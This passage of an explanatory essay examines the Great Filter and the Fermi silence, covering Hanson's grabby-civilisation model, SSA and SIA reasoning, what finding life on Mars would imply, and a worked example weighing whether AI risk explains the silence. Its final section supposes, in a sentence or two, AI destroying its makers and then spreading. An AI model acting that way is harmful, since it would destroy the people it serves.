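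If one civilisation in a thousand becomes grabby, the expected number of other civilisations in the Galaxy's whole history is about 0.1, and the expected number at present is about 0.0001. Astronomers would see no difference if AI doubled or halved the lifetimes of these civilisations. Garrett's figures imply 100 million civilisations in the Galaxy so far, which would fit the model only if $R$ were about a trillion. His filter would then have to be thousands of times stricter than the silence of our Galaxy alone requires, because grabby civilisations from other galaxies could also have reached us.

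So the more civilisations we expect to find in our Galaxy, the more pessimistic we should be about our own future. If we are typical, our chance of becoming grabby is one in $R$. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA lowers this chance further, because it weights each value of $R$ in proportion to its size.

The model is weakest in its starting premise, that humanity has appeared surprisingly early. If small stars can't support advanced life, perhaps because their flares strip away atmospheres, humanity isn't especially early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes all advanced life must follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean planets, for example, would avoid many of the problems. Being early is also surprising only if we treat ourselves as a random draw from all the civilisations that will ever exist, which is SSA reasoning. Under SIA, civilisations that appear in a trillion years'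 time don't make it any less likely that one exists now. Accepting SIA therefore leaves much less need for the deadline, but Olson and Ord's argument about survival depends on SIA.

### Evidence that would separate early from late filters

Discoveries about life could settle more than either rule can. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, compare what astronomers should find if the filter comes late or early. If it comes late, they should find many planets with signs of life but few or none with signs of technology. If it comes early, planets with life should be rarer, but any life that has passed the hard step should have a good chance of developing technology.

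Bostrom has written that he hopes Mars turns out to be sterile, because if life began independently on two planets in one system, it must begin easily, and the filter is more likely to lie ahead of us. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) adds that finding alien life would be worse news the closer that life is to our own stage. Microbes that arose independently on Mars would rule out one possible early filter but leave the later biological steps, while the ruins of an industrial civilisation would rule out nearly all the possible early filters.

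In the Drake equation, discovering independent life on Mars would largely replace Sandberg and colleagues' wide range for $f_l$ with something like the narrow one. The silence would then be much stronger evidence that civilisations don't last, unless later steps such as complex cells are extremely rare. Complex cells may be that rare, since all plants, animals and fungi share a common ancestor, which suggests that such cells evolved successfully only once on Earth, more than two billion years after life began.

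Earth's history can't rule out an early filter. Life appeared fairly soon after the planet became habitable, but this is weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems. Among the few planets that finish all the hard steps in time, each step takes about as long as the others, however improbable it was.

Wilman and colleagues also describe an example based on Hanson's steps. It gives a 1 per cent chance to each of nine biological steps, to having a suitable planetary system and to a civilisation not destroying itself. Together these give each star one chance in $10^{22}$ of producing a successful civilisation, and the observable universe has about $10^{22}$ stars. Self-destruction ends 99 per cent of civilisations in this example, but it accounts for only two of the 22 powers of ten. If no civilisation destroyed itself, we would expect about a hundred successful civilisations in the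 observable universe, and our Galaxy would almost certainly still be silent.

### The risk from AI and the reason for the silence

How likely AI is to destroy us is therefore a separate question from how much of the silence it explains. This holds if AI kills its makers and then spreads, and also if intelligence is rare.

In the worked example, the probability that intelligence is rare, given the silence, is 87.5 per cent. Suppose that, if intelligence is rare, AI has a 30 per cent chance of destroying any civilisation that builds it. There is then a 26 per cent chance that intelligence is rare and AI will destroy us, in which case AI explains essentially none of the silence. The chance that civilisations are common and destroy themselves is only 6.25 per cent, and that figure covers nuclear war, engineered diseases and every other cause as well as AI. On these numbers, AI is at least four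 times as likely to destroy us without explaining the silence as it is to be the reason for it.
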